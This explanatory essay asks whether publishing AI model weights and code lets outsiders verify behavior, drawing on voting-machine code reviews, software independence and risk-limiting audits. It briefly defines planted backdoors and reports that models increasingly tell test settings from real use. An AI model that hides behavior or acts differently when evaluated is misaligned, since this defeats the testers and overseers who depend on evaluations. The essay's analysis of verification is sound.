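# Whether releasing model weights and code lets outsiders verify AI behavior

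## What is released with an open model, and what there is to verify

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Companies that publish weights often argue that doing so lets outsiders check how a model behaves. A large group of firms made this argument in July 2026 in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories write that open weights "allow a broad community of researchers and developers to examine their behavior", find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They compare open weights to open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change, and which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They add that closed models can fail in ways that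 outsiders cannot detect.

The letter appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic still had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organizations when it closed the list. Both sides have commercial interests. A chip maker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while companies that sell access to closed models benefit from keeping them closed. Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems, and the argument about checking takes up little more than a paragraph.

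The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it loses control of them and has little chance of tracking down altered copies or undoing the changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to releasing very capable models for the same reason, since nobody can revoke or update weights that are already out. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also note that a company can never close a model it has opened, though it can open a closed one later. They still count outside scrutiny as a benefit of release, because researchers can look for discrepancies between a developer's claims and a model's actual behavior. The difficulty of tracing altered copies matters for this scrutiny as well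 as for misuse, because a finding about the original weights may not hold for the altered copy that a service is running.

### What a release contains

A working language model needs weights and a program to run them, called inference code. This code converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Training code produces the weights beforehand. It passes training data through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, many times over. Developers usually start with a huge body of general text, then move on to examples of instructions, good answers and human preferences. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich review of how openness affects security and trust, counts the material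 from all these stages as training data, including text that another AI model generated for the purpose.

Developers differ in how much of this they publish.

| Level of release | Weights | Inference code | Training code | Training data | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | No | No | Claude Fable (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
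| Open, with gaps in the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much of it | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) |
| Fully open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) |

Outsiders can send questions to Claude Fable and read the answers, but the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls or approves. They can, however, download Kimi K3, which takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot AI's online description of the model, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights and offers the weights and a code repository under the company's own license, but no training data.

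Apertus 1.5 came out on the same day as the letter. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing center. In its announcement, CSCS (2026), the center says others can inspect and adapt the model because they have access to its data, code and development process. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Even this release was incomplete at first. In *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI's description of the smaller version, the developers promised to release the technical report and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) in the following weeks.

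Nvidia's Nemotron models are hard to place among the upper levels of openness. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses them as the prime example of a spectrum between open weights and open source, since Nvidia publishes a good amount of the training data but not all of it. Zingg and colleagues class Nemotron 3 as fully transparent but mention in a note that Nvidia lacks the right to redistribute some of the data. This may hardly matter to someone who only wants to build on the model, but someone looking for a document that an attacker planted in the data cannot search the unpublished part.

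The label "open" is a poor guide to what is released with a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a license the initiative has approved, but that this does not make them open-source AI. A license sets out what people may do with the files they receive and does not determine which files are released.

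In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma reject the choice between "open" and "closed" and divide AI into components, each of which can be more or less open. These include data, source code and weights, as well as system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) and records of a system's operation. The table above doesn't cover the last two. A developer can publish everything about how it made a model, and outsiders still won't know what instructions a particular business has given the model or what it decided in a particular case.

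### Four claims

When people say outsiders can "verify" an AI model, they may mean several things. Suppose a bank uses a model to read loan applications and recommend approving or rejecting each one, and that the model's developer has published its weights, code and training data.

A provenance claim is a claim that the published data and code produced the weights. The developer of the loan model might say that it trained the model on 400,000 past loan files after removing every applicant's address. If an employee slipped in another batch of files with the addresses still in them, the claim is false, even if the weights look ordinary.

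A behavior claim is a claim that a model with given weights does, or never does, a certain thing. For example, the developer might claim that the model never gives different recommendations for two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A tester can run thousands of such pairs and look for exceptions, but is much less likely to discover that the model approves anyone who lists one obscure employer. Hidden behavior is behavior that a model shows only under conditions a tester is unlikely to try. It is usually called a backdoor if someone planted it deliberately.

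An identity claim is the claim that a deployed system runs the published weights and code unaltered. The deployed system is the model users interact with, together with its instructions, filters, tools, settings and serving software. The bank might instead run a compressed copy to save money, retrain the model on its own customers' data, or add an instruction to be strict with the self-employed. An applicant who sees only a rejection can't tell whether the bank has done any of these things.

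An outcome claim is about results. For example, the bank might claim that no more than 200 of the 10,000 applications it rejected last year deserved approval. Testing that claim requires the applications, the decisions and an agreed way to determine which decisions were right, and the published weights contain none of these.

Proving one claim does not prove the others. A developer can be honest about its training data and still produce a discriminatory model if the old loan files record discriminatory lending. The bank may not run the model that passed every test. Even if it runs that exact model, a scanner that misreads income figures will still cause wrongful rejections, because the model receives the wrong numbers. Conversely, the bank's decisions could all be correct even if the developer lied about the data. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives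 another reason to separate behavior from outcomes: it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in real use.

The July letter is fairly narrow compared with these four claims. Its signatories write about examining behavior and finding vulnerabilities, which falls under the behavior claim. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit developer of fully open models, asks for more. Its *Who gets to understand AI* argues that researchers need the data, code, checkpoints and evaluations to reproduce results and assess claims about safety and reliability. Access to these would extend checking to provenance. Ai2 credits independent researchers who used its published material with finding unintended behaviors and gaps in medical knowledge. These are discoveries about the models, but they don't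 show whether a given bank runs one of those models or whether it turned away the right people.

### Code and weights as things to read

The comparison with open-source software depends on what a reader can learn from the published files. Suppose the bank had screened applications with a conventional program before it adopted the model. The program's source code would contain a line that rejects an application if the monthly payment exceeds a third of the applicant's income. Anyone who knows the programming language can read that rule and object to it. A reviewer who worries about discrimination by neighborhood can search for every line that uses the address, delete one, and predict fairly well what will change. Programmers deliberately write code that is easy to understand and change, since they and their colleagues have to maintain it.

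A file of weights offers nothing comparable. Reading Kimi K3 at one number per second would take almost 89,000 years, but even a short file would be hardly any easier to understand. A weight of, say, 0.013 has no meaning by itself. It is used in many calculations on unrelated subjects, and any rule about income that the model has learned is spread over many such numbers. No person chose the value, so a reader can't work out what someone meant by it, and there is no line marked "address" to search for. Zingg and colleagues describe this as the lack of a clear semantic link between weights and behavior. They add that even with specialized detection tools, nobody can yet trace a clear path from a model's data and weights to what it will do.

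This weakens the "many eyes" argument for open-source software, which holds that every bug is easy to find if enough people look. More readers help with code because each of them might recognize a mistake on sight. Having more people read the weights adds nothing, but having more people test the model does help, so the letter's comparison applies only to testing.

People can read individual training documents, but there is too much data to read in full. The smaller Apertus model alone trained on 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the developer withholds the data, outsiders cannot reconstruct it from the weights. The essay *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares the attempt to taking apart a cake to find out its ingredients and how the baker made it. Its example is a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English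 in the training data, but people who have only the weights can do little more than guess.

The contrast has limits. Bugs in open-source code can also go unnoticed for years, as Zingg and colleagues acknowledge. Every open release also includes ordinary code, to which the many-eyes principle still applies. Some models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, have shipped with malicious loading scripts, which a reviewer can read and flag. Weights also let researchers study a model far more closely than they could a closed one. Anyone with enough hardware can run as many tests as they like, observe the model's internal calculations as it answers, and alter the weights to see what happens. For now, researchers learn about published weights more by experimenting on them than by reading them. Zingg and colleagues tie their skepticism to current tools and expect that better ones may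 require a new assessment.

### Why elections are a useful comparison

Elections raise the same difficulty especially clearly. Computers produce a result that the losers have reason to doubt, and officials have to convince the public without asking anyone to trust the maker of the machines. Well before the current debate over AI, election specialists heard the argument that publishing source code would settle the matter. They reviewed the code of voting machines and found flaws in it, but they came to base their confidence in results on ballot audits that do not depend on the software, a property they call software independence. The rejected loan applicant is in much the same position as the losing candidate. Both want to know whether the result was right, and knowing that the software is open to inspection does little to help them find out.

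## What reviews of voting-machine source code could and could not settle

After the 2000 presidential election exposed the weaknesses of punch-card ballots, American states began to spend federal money on touchscreen voting machines. Many of these machines stored votes only in electronic memory. Official laboratories tested them, but the public could not read the laboratories' analyses or the source code. Manufacturers said that secrecy made the machines safer. Over the next few years, independent computer scientists read the code of several widely used machines, first because of a leak and later because state officials asked them to.

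### Flaws that reviewers found

By 2003, the source code for Diebold's AccuVote-TS touchscreen voting machine had appeared on the internet. Diebold was the second-largest seller of electronic voting machines, and 37 states used its systems. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) examined the program's nearly 50,000 lines and concluded that the system was unsuitable for a general election.

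Poll workers gave each voter a chip card that unlocked the machine for one ballot, and the machine then canceled the card. The software did not use cryptography to check that a card was genuine, so a voter could program a stack of cards at home and vote with each of them, leaving no trace in the machine. A homemade card could also end the voting early. The machine saved votes to a file in the order people cast them, so a poll worker who noted the order of voters and later got the file could work out how each person had voted.

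Maryland hired two firms and Ohio hired a third to do their own analyses. All three supported the findings, and many of the problems remained in newer versions of the software. Testers from RABA, one of the firms, carried out some of the attacks in a mock election. Official certification had also missed some problems. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) reviewed Diebold software for California partly because the testing laboratories had never thoroughly examined one component of it.

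In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a much larger study from the University of California, covering the systems of Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some teams read the source code, while others, called red teams, attacked working machines. The study ran from May 31 to July 20. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the teams found a wide range of critical vulnerabilities even in that short time.

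Wagner, who led the source code review, reported significant security problems in all three systems (*Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, a slide presentation). One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Sequoia had invented its own way of encrypting passwords, which only added a few letters to the end. In one place Diebold's programmers had reserved memory for a single character and then copied an entire file name into it. An experienced programmer can recognize this kind of mistake, a buffer overflow, on sight. It lets surplus data spill into neighboring memory, where an attacker may be able to use it to take control of the machine.

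The most serious finding was that malicious software could spread by itself. An attacker with no special access could put harmful data on the memory card of one Diebold machine. When officials uploaded the results on election night, the card would infect the county's central machines. Those machines would write the malicious code onto the memory cards for the next election, infecting every polling place in the county.

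Rubin (2007), who had worked on the 2003 Diebold analysis, thought in *California source code study results* that the reports should end the use of these machines in public elections. Bowen, the California Secretary of State, did not end their use. Her office may withdraw approval from any voting system it finds "defective or otherwise unacceptable", and on August 3, 2007, she withdrew approval from every system in the study, then reapproved each one with conditions. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, she did this mainly to put all the rules for a system in a single document. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting, except for one machine in each polling place for voters with disabilities.

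California set no limit on the number of Hart machines, according to SC Media's *California decertifies four e-voting companies*. A fourth vendor, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), lost its approval because it missed a deadline for submitting information. The new conditions included tighter security and more post-election checks, and most Californians could expect to vote on paper in the February 2008 presidential primary.

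According to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*, Sequoia called the study "a helpful theoretical exercise" with unrealistic procedures, and Diebold had similar concerns. This was a weak defense of the software, since nobody disputes that "diebold" is a bad password. But the vendors were right that a flaw shows only what an attacker could do. Neither the Diebold analysis nor the California study showed that anyone had used these flaws to change a result. Bowen could decide whether counties should keep using the machines without knowing whether anyone had. But a losing candidate needs to know what actually happened, and one in Florida had just asked that question.

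### The missing votes in Sarasota County

In November 2006 Vern Buchanan, a Republican, beat Christine Jennings, a Democrat, in the race for Florida's 13th congressional district by 369 votes out of 238,249. In Sarasota County, the largest in the district, 18,412 ballots recorded no vote for either candidate. These missing votes, which election officials call undervotes, made up 12.9 percent of ballots in Sarasota but 2 to 6 percent in the district's other four counties. The figures come from *Results of GAO's Testing of Voting Systems Used in Sarasota County* (Barkakati, 2008). Barkakati was acting chief technologist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress.

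Jennings won about 53 percent of the votes that Sarasota County recorded. Nobody knows whether the missing votes would have split the same way, but if they had, she would have gained about 1,000 votes on Buchanan and taken the seat.

Sarasota used the iVotronic, a touchscreen machine from ES&S. Voters touched names on a series of screens, checked a summary of their choices and pressed a button to cast their ballots. The machine then saved those choices to three memory chips, with no paper copy, so a recount could only read the same records again. Some voters complained that they had chosen a candidate in the race but didn't see their choice on the summary. Others had not noticed the race until the summary showed it blank, and many found the screens slow to respond.

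Florida's Department of State asked eight experts to find out whether the machine's firmware, the software built into it, had caused the undervotes. Six of them read the code, and the other two helped with planning and the report. Two programmers from ES&S spent a day and a half answering the experts' questions. Their report, *Software Review and Security Analysis of the ES&S iVotronic* (Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues, February 2007), gave the experts' unanimous opinion that the firmware "did not cause or contribute to" the undervotes.

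The reviewers reached their conclusion by listing thirty possible causes and trying to rule out each one. One was that a single faulty voting session might damage ballots the machine had already stored. They spent about twenty hours on the code that could write to the memory chips, and found that only one place in the program could store a ballot and that it checked for free space first. Another was that the machine behaved differently on Election Day than in tests, so they read every part of the program that used the clock and found nothing harmful.

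Reading the code also settled a question about a statistical pattern. Two academics, Walter Mebane and David Dill, had noticed that machines with many undervotes also tended to log a certain error message. The reviewers traced the message through the program and found that it came from a harmless bug or from particular actions by poll workers, and that neither affected how the machine recorded votes.

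The reviewers also found serious vulnerabilities. A poll worker inserted a cartridge to start each voting session, and an attacker could load a cartridge with data that overflowed a buffer and gave the attacker control of the machine. A virus could then spread between machines and cartridges and finally erase itself. The reviewers admitted that they could not absolutely rule out such an attack, because a perfect one would leave no evidence.

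The reviewers still thought an attack very unlikely, mostly for reasons unrelated to the code. Charlotte County, which used the same machines, had an undervote rate of about 26 percent in a different race, for state attorney general, and Lee County's rate was only slightly lower. An attacker would have had to attack all three counties separately. Someone capable of that could have quietly switched votes from one candidate to the other, and would have had little reason to create such an obvious gap.

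### What the reviewers took for granted

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a machine runs. The Sarasota reviewers assumed that the compiler had worked correctly. They also assumed that the firmware was built from the source code they were reading and that the machines ran this firmware on Election Day. They did not try to rebuild the firmware. Both ES&S and the state told them that the compiler and related tools had worked correctly.

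Yasinsac and colleagues acknowledged that their observations would be "irrelevant" if the machines had run software other than the code they reviewed. The state had compared the firmware of six machines with the certified version after the election and found no differences, but altered software could in principle have run during the election and then replaced itself with the original. The reviewers also had no access to the software inside the touchscreen's controller or to some components from other companies.

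The team acknowledged that nobody can follow every path through a large program, and that a reviewer can overlook a mistake as easily as the programmer who made it. Mathematical techniques can prove that a program lacks certain defects, but the team didn't use them. For these reasons, it didn't claim to have found every bug. It concluded that other reviewers might find bugs it had missed, but probably none that had caused the undervotes.

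The team nevertheless defended code review as "an effective and powerful way to analyze" a voting machine. Reviewers can find defects that no test election would reveal, because a test shows only how the machine handles the inputs tried. The reviewers doubted, for example, that standard election tests would have uncovered the cartridge vulnerability, which they had found by reading the code. They recommended combining code review with testing and statistics, and thought that statistics alone could not replace it.

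### GAO tests the assumptions

Jennings contested the result in the House of Representatives, and a House task force asked GAO for help. In October 2007 GAO concluded that the earlier reviews and tests gave some assurance but not enough. It proposed further tests and carried them out in November and December. Each test addressed a different claim, in the sense used earlier for the bank's loan model.

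The first was the claim that the source code the experts had read produced the certified firmware. GAO staff went to an ES&S office in Rockford, Illinois, and watched the company rebuild the firmware from a sealed copy of the code that Florida had kept. The result was identical to the certified version. This supported one of the Sarasota team's main assumptions, although ES&S used its own tools for the rebuild.

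To check whether the county's machines ran the certified firmware, Barkakati and colleagues took a random sample of 115 of the 1,499 machines that had recorded votes. They opened each one, removed the firmware chip and compared its contents with the certified version. All 115 matched, so GAO could say with 99 percent confidence that no more than 60 machines had different firmware. If 61 or more had been different, the chance of a random sample this size including none of them would have been less than 1 percent.

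This was far stronger evidence than the state's six machines had provided. GAO had also found that the undervotes were spread across machines and precincts, so a few dozen altered machines could not have caused most of them. But the race was so close that 60 machines could have decided it if each had lost seven votes for Jennings. The comparison showed only what the chips contained a year after the election. The county had used 681 of the machines in later elections and kept the other 818 in storage. GAO took about half its sample from each group and checked seals and activity logs to confirm that nobody had used the stored machines since the election.

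The remaining tests concerned the machines' behavior. GAO counted 112 common ways to vote in the race, such as choosing one candidate, going back a page and switching to the other. Earlier tests had covered only 13. GAO staff cast 224 ballots on ten machines, trying each way twice, and filmed the work so that others could check it against the script. The machines recorded every choice correctly. The staff then deliberately misaligned the touchscreens of two machines and cast 39 more ballots. The screens became hard to use, but each machine recorded the choice it displayed.

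GAO said it had "increased assurance, but not absolute assurance" that the machines had not caused the undervotes, and it recommended no further testing of the software. It explained that absolute assurance was impossible because nobody could recreate the conditions of the election. One way to get more assurance is to test machines under election conditions on election day, but it was too late to do this for the Sarasota election.

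### Why nobody could recover the votes

The investigators examined where the firmware came from, whether the machines ran it and how it behaved, but this work couldn't show how the voters who cast the 18,412 ballots had meant to vote. A stored ballot with no choice in the race looks the same whether the voter skipped the race on purpose, failed to see it or chose a candidate but the machine lost the choice. Officials couldn't ask the voters because the ballots were secret. Even a perfect review that found a bug would have explained how votes went missing without revealing whose votes they were.

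Most attention turned to the ballot's design. The first screen had two long headings followed by a single race, for the US Senate. The second put the two candidates for Congress at the top, above a long list of candidates for governor, and voters who expected the same layout could easily miss the race for Congress. The summary showed that the voter had made no selection in that race, but the machine gave an explicit warning only if someone tried to cast a completely blank ballot.

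A good deal of evidence suggested that the ballot layout caused the undervotes. The attorney general's race in Charlotte and Lee counties had a similar layout, while races there with a screen to themselves did not have high undervote rates. Sarasota's rate fell on Election Day, after poll workers had begun reminding people to check their ballots. Initial results from an informal experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that 60 percent of people missed a two-candidate race next to a long list for governor. Mebane and Dill doubted that the layout could explain all the undervotes, and it doesn't easily account for the voters who said that their choice had disappeared. Yasinsac and colleagues found the layout explanation consistent with their results but said that neither statistics nor code review could settle it. The layout is still the best-supported explanation, because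 it accounts for the undervotes in all three counties without assuming an attack or a bug that appeared nowhere else.

In May 2007, three months after the experts cleared the firmware, Florida passed a law that generally required paper ballots read by optical scanners starting in July 2008, with an exemption for voters with disabilities. The Sarasota reviewers thought a printed record of each touchscreen vote would have given investigators some more information but probably would not have prevented the undervotes or ended the controversy, because voters who ignored the summary screen would probably have ignored a printout too.

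They were probably right that paper would not have made people notice the race. But with hand-marked ballots, officials can see whether a voter filled in an oval that the scanner failed to count. Investigators in Sarasota could have used such ballots to separate the voters who left the race blank from any whose votes the software had lost, which they spent a year trying to do indirectly. Officials still can't tell from a paper ballot why a voter left a race blank.

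### The argument over open-source voting software

None of the companies had published the code in these cases. The Diebold analysis relied on a leak, while reviewers in California and Florida had permission from state officials. The question of what publication would add came up again in 2017, after reports that Russian hackers had attacked the voting systems of 39 states. *To Protect Voting, Use Open-Source Software* (Woolsey and Fox, 2017), published in the *New York Times*, argued that voting machines should run on open-source software. R. James Woolsey was a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and Brian Fox was a programmer and the lead technologist of two associations that develop open-source voting systems.

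Their main argument was the "many eyes" one, and they added that fixing bugs promptly would deter attackers. They said current voting systems relied on Microsoft's operating system, which only the company's employees could fix. They also said the Defense Department and NASA used open-source software because it was more secure, and they accused Microsoft of lobbying against open systems. They did not see open code as a substitute for paper records, because they thought officials could not run an effective recount without them.

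Eight specialists replied three weeks later in *Open-Source Software Won't Ensure Election Security* (Bishop, Stark, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017), calling it "a dangerous fallacy" to assume that open-source systems are more secure than closed ones, or the reverse. They included Matt Bishop, who had led California's red teams and read the Sarasota code, the statistician Philip Stark and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. Josh Benaloh worked for Microsoft's research division, so each side included someone with a professional interest in the outcome.

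The specialists pointed out that nobody could guarantee that a voting machine was running the intended software, whether or not that software was open. Publishing the code also gives it to attackers, who need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. In 2014 a bug called Heartbleed, which had gone unnoticed in widely used open-source software, affected millions of websites and devices. Releasing a fix can be dangerous too, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. The specialists recalled a fix that came out late on a Friday afternoon. Within half an hour, attackers around the world were exploiting the flaw on computers whose owners hadn't yet installed it.

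The source code of the voting program is also only one part of the system. To trust a machine, analysts would need to examine its operating system, compiler and hardware, and even watch the factory build it. Even perfect software can fail to protect an election if, for example, someone posts an administrator's password on a website. The specialists therefore asked instead how to make sure that results are accurate when nobody can trust the computers. One of their answers was to have people check the electronic totals against paper records that voters had verified.

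They said there were "excellent reasons" to adopt open-source voting systems. The public arguably ought to own its voting systems. Open code would let people check what vendors say about their software, and might cost far less to buy and maintain. Counties could adapt it to their needs and choose among companies competing to provide technical support. Developers could also design open systems that made comparison with paper records easier than commercial systems did.

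Woolsey and Fox had a stronger case that publishing source code helps people find bugs than that it protects votes. In the Diebold case, outsiders selected by neither the company nor any state found flaws in already certified machines, as publication is meant to allow. Kohno and colleagues thought that Diebold would have written better code if it had known that outsiders would read it, and they called open source "a good start". They had also shown that attackers could have discovered even the most serious outsider attacks without seeing the code, so secrecy had protected Diebold's machines less than the company believed. But they added that someone would still have to check that the machines ran the published code and that the compiler translated it faithfully. The 2017 reply expanded on this reservation, which neither Woolsey nor Fox had answered.

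### What code review is still for

People who had read voting-machine source code were among the first to conclude that reading it was not enough. Reviewers can show that a program has a flaw by pointing to it, but if they find none, their confidence that the program is sound depends on how much they read and how well. Yasinsac and colleagues wrote that no software review could provide absolute assurance that a program was free of faults. Reviewers also cannot certify a particular election result, since it depends as well on which software the machines ran, how officials set them up and what voters did. Bishop, who took part in both the Sarasota review and the 2017 reply, joined the other specialists in arguing that open code would not remove the need to audit results.

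The reviewers disagreed more about how far paper could make up for bad software. Kohno and colleagues wrote that once voters can check a paper record of their votes, the correctness of the software "no longer matters", since officials can count the paper. The Sarasota team held that no paper trail or procedure could systematically ensure the integrity of an election run on faulty software. Kohno and colleagues have the better case on the question of who won, provided that voters check the paper and officials keep it safe. But by reading the code, reviewers discovered that a poll worker could learn how each person had voted on a Diebold machine, which counting ballots would never have revealed.

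Code review therefore remained part of certification. In May 2007 Florida commissioned a review of Diebold's software before deciding whether to certify it. Kohno and Bishop both worked on the review, *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software* (2007), with Gardner, Yasinsac and colleagues. In October 2007 the California Secretary of State published a source code report on ES&S's InkaVote Plus, the system that had missed the deadline, and approved the system with conditions the following January. Officials in both states used the findings to decide whether counties could use a machine. To check after an election whether the machine had counted correctly, they needed ballots that people could count without it.

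## How election audits stopped depending on the software

By 2004, according to Appel and Stark's *Evidence-Based Elections* (2020), most experts agreed that voting machines without paper were unsafe, because fraudulent software could steal votes and leave nothing trustworthy to recount. The debate still had no precise term for the problem. In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), Rivest and Wack proposed the term “software independence” to the committee drafting new federal guidelines for voting machines.

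A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. The software may still have bugs or even malicious code, but if it changes who wins, people must be able to detect that without relying on the software.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, suggests testing a voting system for software independence by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any of its software. If the attacker could then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. Rivest doesn't accept the software itself as evidence of a problem, because it is too hard to evaluate. The maxim behind the approach is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". A touchscreen that stores votes only in its memory fails the test, while paper ballots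 counted by a scanner pass because people can count the same ballots by hand.

Software independence has a strong and a weak form. Both let officials discover an error, but only the strong form lets them correct a wrong outcome without running the election again. The same machine may have either form, depending on the law. A touchscreen that prints a record of each vote is strongly software-independent if officials may legally count the printouts as ballots, and weakly software-independent if the printouts can only show that something went wrong. *Don't just trust, always verify* (Greenhalgh and Jefferson, 2025) describes a recovery in DeKalb County, Georgia, where a configuration error in 2022 left one candidate with very few votes. A hand count of the ballots showed that she had won.

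### Why checking the software is not enough

The federal guidelines of 2005 already had rules for installing certified software on the machines and confirming on election day that it was running. Rivest and Wack recommended these checks, but objected that people sometimes mistook them for proof that the software was free of errors. The checks ensure only that a machine has the software a laboratory tested, and the laboratory may have missed something. In the terms used earlier for the bank's loan model, they support an identity claim but do not settle the outcome claim. The same limit applied in Sarasota, where GAO found the certified firmware on all 115 machines it sampled.

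Another safeguard is parallel testing, in which officials take some machines out of service on election day, enter a day's worth of scripted votes and check whether the totals match the script. Rivest and Wack objected that a failed test shows a fault in the software but not whether the fault changed the outcome, so officials could only assume the worst and perhaps repeat the election. The test may also miss a fault. It probably would not have caught the one in a system that should have held 10,000 votes but had room for only 3,000. That system lost 4,400 votes in one election, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Rivest later added that malicious software might work correctly until an accomplice among the real voters gave it a signal.

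Rivest and Wack thought it reasonable to ban software-dependent systems altogether. They thought that if officials allowed such systems anyway, the manufacturer should have to supply a formal proof that the software was correct. The 2008 version added two conditions, that the manufacturer should publish the source code and that the machine should permit proof that it was running the intended software.

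### Gaps in the definition

The definition stayed informal until Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) put it into mathematical form in *A Declaration of Software Independence*. They found that several of its words hid assumptions. Most importantly, whether an error is detectable depends on how one looks for it. They therefore define software independence as a property of a voting system together with a stated set of audits, and leave out audits that are illegal, too slow or too expensive for election offices. A system that fails today might pass once someone invents a new forensic method.

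Read literally, the 2006 definition also allows a useless system that rejects every result, because such a system never accepts a wrong one. Jamroga and colleagues therefore require that an audit never reject the result of a system that worked correctly.

The original 2006 definition also requires only that detection be possible, however unlikely. In one example, a scanner makes an image of every paper ballot and officials publish the images. Auditors count the images, then compare one randomly chosen paper ballot with its image. This system meets the definition, but if the software altered 2 percent of the images, the auditors have only a 2 percent chance of picking one of them. Rivest said in 2008 that detection should be sufficiently likely, but did not make this part of the definition. One of the new versions requires a minimum probability of detection.

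The definition also assumes that everything other than the software works correctly. In another example, one trusted official counts the paper ballots in private and raises an alarm if the total differs from the machine's. This system is software-independent, even though the official could announce a false result. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out that the definition removes the need to trust software but doesn't specify which procedures or evidence people should trust instead. Paper ballots are no better as evidence than records in a hacked machine if someone could have swapped them in a storeroom.

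A voting system that allows checks protects an election only if someone carries them out. In Monmouth County, New Jersey, the voting system counted several precincts twice in 2022, and officials certified the losing candidate as the winner. Greenhalgh and Jefferson report that the error was discovered only months later, when a recount showed that the original result was wrong. Jamroga and colleagues distinguish between a system that is verifiable and an election that someone has verified. They still see value in testing code, because it helps an election run smoothly, as long as confidence in the outcome does not depend on it.

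The idea entered federal policy in February 2021 with version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. Under Principle 9.1, an error or fault in a system's software or hardware "cannot cause an undetectable change in election results". This is broader than the 2006 definition, which covered only software. But states may ignore the guidelines, and new versions take effect slowly. According to Greenhalgh and Jefferson, all the federally certified equipment in use in August 2025 had passed tests based on the 2005 guidelines.

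### Evidence-based elections

Software independence makes it possible to check an election result, but other procedures have to do the checking. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Stark and Wagner, 2012), which has the same main title as Appel and Stark's later article, combined software independence and these procedures into one framework. Wagner had led California's source code review. He and Stark argued that officials should give the public convincing evidence that the reported winner really won, instead of asking it to rely on equipment certification.

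Rivest and Virza's *Software Independence Revisited* quotes Stark and Wagner's formula, "evidence = auditability + auditing". Auditability comes from a strongly software-independent voting system, which leaves a trustworthy record of the votes, usually on paper. Auditing starts with a compliance audit, which checks that the paper record is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. A risk-limiting audit then checks whether a sample of the paper supports the reported outcome. The voting software is not part of the evidence. Stark and Wagner also suspected that slow and expensive certification was holding back better voting systems.

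The compliance audit is mostly bookkeeping. In Appel and Stark's description, officials check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the total cast, spoiled and left blank. They also compare the number cast with the signatures in the poll book, where voters sign in. They count the physical paper because using the voting system's own count would rely on the system being audited. They compare the numbers on ballot box seals with those recorded when staff applied them, and review custody logs and surveillance video. At least two staff members should have been with the ballots whenever they were not locked up or under surveillance. For mailed ballots, officials check the signatures and whether each voter received the right ballot.

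Skipping this stage can make an audit worse than no audit. If someone has replaced a box of ballots, a perfect hand count may confirm the wrong winner or even overturn a correct result. Appel and Stark call an audit of untrustworthy paper "security theater".

A cryptographic record can also serve in place of paper. In some systems, voters get a coded receipt that lets them check that their vote reached the count unaltered, but doesn't let them prove to anyone how they voted. Rivest and Wack considered these systems software-independent. Election officials have piloted them but have not widely adopted them for political elections.

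### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Many states used to check a fixed share of ballots or precincts, whatever the margin. *Auditing Elections*, a set of course notes, explains the problem with this approach. Researchers first asked how many ballots officials had to examine to be likely to find at least one error. But officials will almost always find one among hand-marked ballots, because scanners occasionally misread a mark, and a single misread ballot isn't enough to tell who won. Audits should instead test whether the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough.

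A risk-limiting audit, which Stark introduced in 2007, has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. With a risk limit of 5 percent, if the machines named the wrong winner, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count that corrects the result. If the machines rarely name the wrong winner, far fewer than one in twenty confirmed results will be wrong. An unlucky sample cannot make the rightful winner lose, because auditors overturn a result only after counting every ballot.

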